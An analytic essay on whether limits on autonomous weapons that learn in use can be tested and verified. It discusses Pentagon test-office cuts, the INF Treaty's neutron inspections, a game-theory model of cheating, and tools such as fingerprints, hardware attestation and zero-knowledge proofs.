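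The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and leaves an important gap by excluding reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It covers a truck classifier, but not steering software trained by trial and error or planning assistants built on language models. The evidence of unplanned tactics and weakened restraint is strongest for these excluded systems. Leaving them out is honest, because a manual can't prescribe methods that nobody has developed. The Pentagon's developmental testing office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods and tools it needs are still emerging.

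The office responsible for operational tests was shrinking as the guidance grew. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025).

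Sources disagree about how large the office had been. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June, and 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126. Military Times counted 82 civilians before the order. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilian posts and had recovered only some of them by January.

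The number of weapon programmes on its oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but GAO found that the remaining staff still had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, though the reorganization had streamlined some processes. The order also ended the office's contract support from a research institute that managed its test data, and for about two months staff could not use the central collection, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Staff need old test data to compare a new version of a system with the approved one.

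GAO concluded that the cuts limited how deeply and how widely the office could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO was concerned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented faults. It had not found a weapon that failed because of the cuts, and it may be too early to find one. By May 2026, the office had missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganization had affected its testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

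The gap is especially wide for programmes that use a faster route to develop and field prototypes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them, and GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using this route to avoid operational tests, according to the Warren letter. GAO had also made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for updating test policies, including iterative testing and digital twins, detailed simulations that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, but as of August it had not addressed any of them, according to the letter.

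Congress has tried to protect the office through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. But even the staff of early 2025 could not have examined every version of a weapon that changed weekly. If each of the 173 programmes updated one model a week, they would produce about 9,000 new versions a year, or 200 for each of the 45 civilian posts. The office would have to approve automated test procedures and check a sample of their results. This could work well if the people checking understood the procedures and had the authority to stop an update.

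Outsiders are now less able to see whether it does. In 2026 the office removed its unclassified annual reports from public view, including those that had been available for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but the reports were one of the few ways other governments could learn how thoroughly the United States tests its weapons.

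## Can states check that others keep limits on learning weapons?

The Pentagon's testing office no longer publishes its annual reports, and even those would not have shown another government whether a particular American drone was learning. Under any agreement on learning weapons, a state that keeps to a limit takes a risk if its rival does not. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that reciprocity was the key to whether armies obeyed the laws of war, and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

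Agreements can work without inspectors. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do not require inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked some of their nuclear agreements with their own satellites. Satellites can count missile silos, but not detect what a drone's software has learned.

### Two missiles and a neutron detector

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads. The treaty did not cover the SS-25, which carried one warhead and had a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled on trucks, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25. In the field, the SS-25 sat inside a sealed canister. American negotiators worried that such a canister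 might contain an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the two missiles externally identical, which slightly overstates their similarity. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger. The treaty, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), allowed each side to build a missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. Still, nobody could tell which missile was inside a closed canister by looking at it.

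The two governments agreed to count neutrons instead:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and measured the fast neutrons that came through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
2. At later inspections, the team measured the outside of each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data.
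3. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. If not, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. At the end, the inspectors chose one canister at random, and the Soviet side opened it whatever the reading had been.

The neutrons came from the warheads, so the detector directly measured what distinguished the two missiles. If three similar warheads give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one, their reading is about 200 per cent above the benchmark, so even a tolerance of 50 per cent leaves little room for a mistake. The reading also revealed little else about the missile. It remained good evidence after the inspectors left, because the Soviet Union could have changed the result only by bringing in a different missile.

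### What has no counterpart in software

A permitted autonomous weapon and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, and that inspectors who can see a vehicle's sensors may still not know what algorithm it uses. Even if they examine the software, the owner can replace it after they leave, which is far quicker than building another missile. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable measurement that reveals harmful behaviour in advance. Research into what happens inside neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

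Learning also makes inspections less reliable, because a weapon's behaviour can change after an inspection even if its owner keeps every promise. An inspector who later finds different weights cannot tell from the weights alone whether engineers installed them or the weapon learned them. Even the owner may not know how the new weights affect the weapon's behaviour.

Accidental violations have destroyed agreements. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states find it harder to keep rules that they can break by accident. If a drone can learn to attack buses, a state could accidentally break a limit on what the drone may attack.

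Inspections are also hard to schedule because new abilities can appear unexpectedly in AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Months between visits may be acceptable for a missile base, but the drone in the bus example changed in a fraction of a second.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

States often have good reasons to refuse the extra access that checking would seem to require. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and that sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

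Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each round, the secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. Let G be what the cheat gains from success, compared with what it gets when the deal collapses, and let S be the total value that the deal creates. Leaving out a discount for the future, a deal is possible only if

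[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose by exposure, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round, the watcher needs to detect about 22 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the right side is 11 and the left side cannot exceed 10, so even perfect detection is not enough.

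Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow compared with the other side's ability to respond (a small λ). This is reasonable for battleships and missiles, but much less so for an update that could switch on learning across a fleet of drones overnight. The prospects for limiting software may therefore be worse than their model suggests.

A deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies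 could count because they were so large and took so long to build.

The INF negotiators had the same difficulty. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

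A learned truck classifier is much harder to inspect safely. Anyone with a copy of its weights could test thousands of disguises until they found one it missed. The owner's test records would reveal the same weaknesses. An army that was complying fully might therefore refuse to show inspectors the weights or the test records.

A neutral inspector could help by looking at everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector to resist infiltration, and Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq.

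### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the usual problems of verification interact in AI, so that "an improvement in one can worsen another". Better analysis software can detect more violations from the same data, but it can also extract more secrets, so the inspected state shares less data. The resulting doubt gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying again.

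How much doubt a government accepts is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and they could not determine how many inspections were enough. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

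Daley's example is an imaginary agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but the same loop could easily affect learning weapons. If a state had to report every new version of its drones' software, an enemy could work out from the dates alone how long the state's engineers needed to respond to a new disguise. If retraining took 30 days, the enemy would know roughly how often to repaint its trucks.

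Daley wants experts to measure what information each monitoring tool leaks before governments adopt it, and to jointly test claims about evasion. He expects this to slow the loop but not stop it.

### Fingerprints, attestation and proofs

Several proposed tools are designed to confirm one narrow fact without revealing anything else. Harack (2026) says in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is also cautiously optimistic, but would be surprised if tools from industry provided as much secrecy as states demand in arms control.

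The simplest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives it too. A state could give its rival the fingerprint of an approved model without revealing the weights, and an inspector could later check that the file in a weapon still matched.

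A toy version shows what this proves. Suppose that the classifier in the bus example has three weights, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.16, and that the bus's features are 3, 1 and 1. To make a fingerprint, write the weights as ten-thousandths, multiply them by 13, 31 and 101, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

13 × 500 + 31 × 1,800 + 101 × 1,600 = 223,900, which leaves 572

The drone then sees the bus once with the wrong label. The table shows the result for the two step sizes used earlier.

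| Version | Weights | Bus's score | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.05, 0.18, 0.16 | 0.62 | 572 |
| After a step of size 0.01 | 0.0614, 0.1838, 0.1638 | 0.63 | 91 |
| After a step of size 0.5 | 0.62, 0.37, 0.35 | 0.93 | 450 |

The fingerprint changes both times, and the version that would attack the bus happens to have the number closer to the original, but the size of the difference is meaningless. A match would prove only that the weights are the approved ones. If the approved version already mistook some other bus for a truck, a system with the matching fingerprint, 572, would still make that mistake.

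This toy function has only 997 possible results, so a cheat could quickly find other weights that also give 572. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, which makes it a good check on a frozen model. With online learning, the fingerprint changes at every step that alters the weights, so an inspector would expect a mismatch even from an honest owner. If a system adapts through memory, its fingerprint either changes with every stored note or doesn't cover the notes, in which case the inspector can't use it to check them.

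Nor does a matching file prove that the weapon is running it, since the owner could show inspectors one file and use another. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this with a chip that holds a secret key:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the software that the weapon has loaded.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its key.
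4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. AI Frontiers cites the Secure Enclave in every iPhone as an example of security built into hardware. A weapon is harder to secure this way because the inspector distrusts its owner. A state can take its own drone apart in a laboratory and try to extract the key, or hide a second computer in the drone. The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the chip, and each would suspect that a chip made by the other contained a hidden off switch.

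Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would continuously monitor a weapon and alert inspectors to any change in its software. They think this needs further technical advances, and warn that a routine update just before a conflict might look like a violation. A weapon that learns online would trigger alerts almost constantly, because learning changes its software.

A zero-knowledge proof could give some evidence of how a model behaves, beyond confirming which model it is. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an owner could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint made no mistakes on 3,000 agreed pictures of civilian vehicles, while keeping the weights secret. But the proof would cover only those pictures, and an owner who saw them in advance could train the model to pass. The methods are also immature. *Verifying International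 Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of this kind did not hide a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, which developers often keep secret.

Inspectors could also monitor how new software enters a weapon. They could put seals on maintenance ports and require an update counter that can only go up, so that an owner who had reported three updates would have to explain a reading of five. Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting code that must not change into read-only memory or specialized chips. A state could still replace the chips, but doing that in a thousand drones would take technicians and time, somewhat as building missiles does. These measures suit offline retraining. In online learning, the new information comes in through the camera, which inspectors can't seal because the weapon needs it to see.

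Many researchers would rather monitor computing power, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers one of the most promising areas. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so monitoring them could help with the commercial models behind planning assistants, but a small classifier that adjusts its weights in flight needs very little computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that verifying a property of every use of a model is difficult, and suggests keeping the weights in a few monitored places, which an army can't do if it copies the model onto every drone.

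### What stays the same while a weapon learns

In a learning weapon, the program that runs the learning and the monitor that enforces limits from outside can each have a stable fingerprint. Inspectors could check both without seeing the weights.

Inspectors who checked the learning program would find out the step size, where the labels come from, and whether the learner can write to the monitor's code, but not what the weapon will learn. In the bus example, the program worked as designed, and with a correct label it would have lowered the bus's score. The result depended on data that no inspector could have seen beforehand.

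The monitor is more useful because it contains the limits. Inspectors could confirm that a drone's code enforces a geofence, a time limit and a maximum number of attacks. They probably could not learn the fence's location, since that would reveal the plan of attack. If the monitor contained a frozen classifier that could veto targets, the fingerprint would show a rival that learning could not add targets. This seems the most promising arrangement for a weapon that learns in use, although the armies that most want online learning would have the least reason to accept the veto.

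### Smaller steps

States could instead limit things that outsiders can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for example, that states worried about swarms could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever their software. Such a ban would cover learning drones without anyone having to define learning. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile when the real concern was nuclear warheads. After the war in Ukraine, however, few armies are likely to give up small drones altogether.

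Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without binding limits. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, inspired by the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A channel for discussing incidents could stop an accident from becoming a battle, but only if the vessel's owner can explain what happened. Fujimoto and Benz warn that a government that cannot convincingly explain an AI failure, or promise that it will not happen again, will lose the other side's trust. Good records would help explain a failure. If a drone stored a fingerprint of its weights after every learning step, its owner could at least show that the weights had changed since launch, though not that the change was an accident.

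States could also agree on how to test learning weapons, for instance by always comparing a new version with the approved one. Each state would still test its own weapons in private, but shared methods can help prepare for a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing.

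Notification is the easiest measure. A state would tell others before it fielded a weapon that learns in use, and would describe the limits on that learning. The state could lie, but its own engineers and officers would then have a specific false claim to expose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes among its six approaches to verification. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, low-tech methods are likely to be critical if states need verification soon.

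### Would a rival cheat?

Some strategists consider all of this naive. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement to slow the United States down and then break it, while American law would force the United States to comply. They consider meaningful verification of an adversary almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, a phishing campaign, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them. They would rather deny China advanced chips and other inputs.

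The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit anything they consider critical to their political goals.

The point about general-purpose models is strong for planning assistants but weaker for a weapon with a separate monitor, because inspectors can examine the monitor without determining what the rest of the software might do. Denying China chips would not solve the problem either, since a small classifier can learn on modest hardware.

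The historical evidence that sceptics cite is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany worked while they lasted, so the treaty failed mainly because it wasn't enforced. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that older International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. Yet in every case someone discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. This record is less reassuring for software, because a nuclear programme takes years, which leaves time to catch what inspectors first missed.

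The end of the INF Treaty supports both sides. The right to inspect expired in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. It eventually withdrew, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). By then, the two countries had destroyed all the missiles they had declared under the treaty, and a later violation did not undo that. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

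How much a rival would want to cheat depends on what it would have to give up under the agreement. Dodge and Hochberg mainly discuss limits on the most advanced AI, which both governments regard as essential to national power. A ban on target-recognition software that learns during an attack would be far narrower, and most commanders seem to have little use for such software now. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G would be small, so a deal might survive with weak monitoring. But G would rise quickly if one army used such a weapon successfully in a war.
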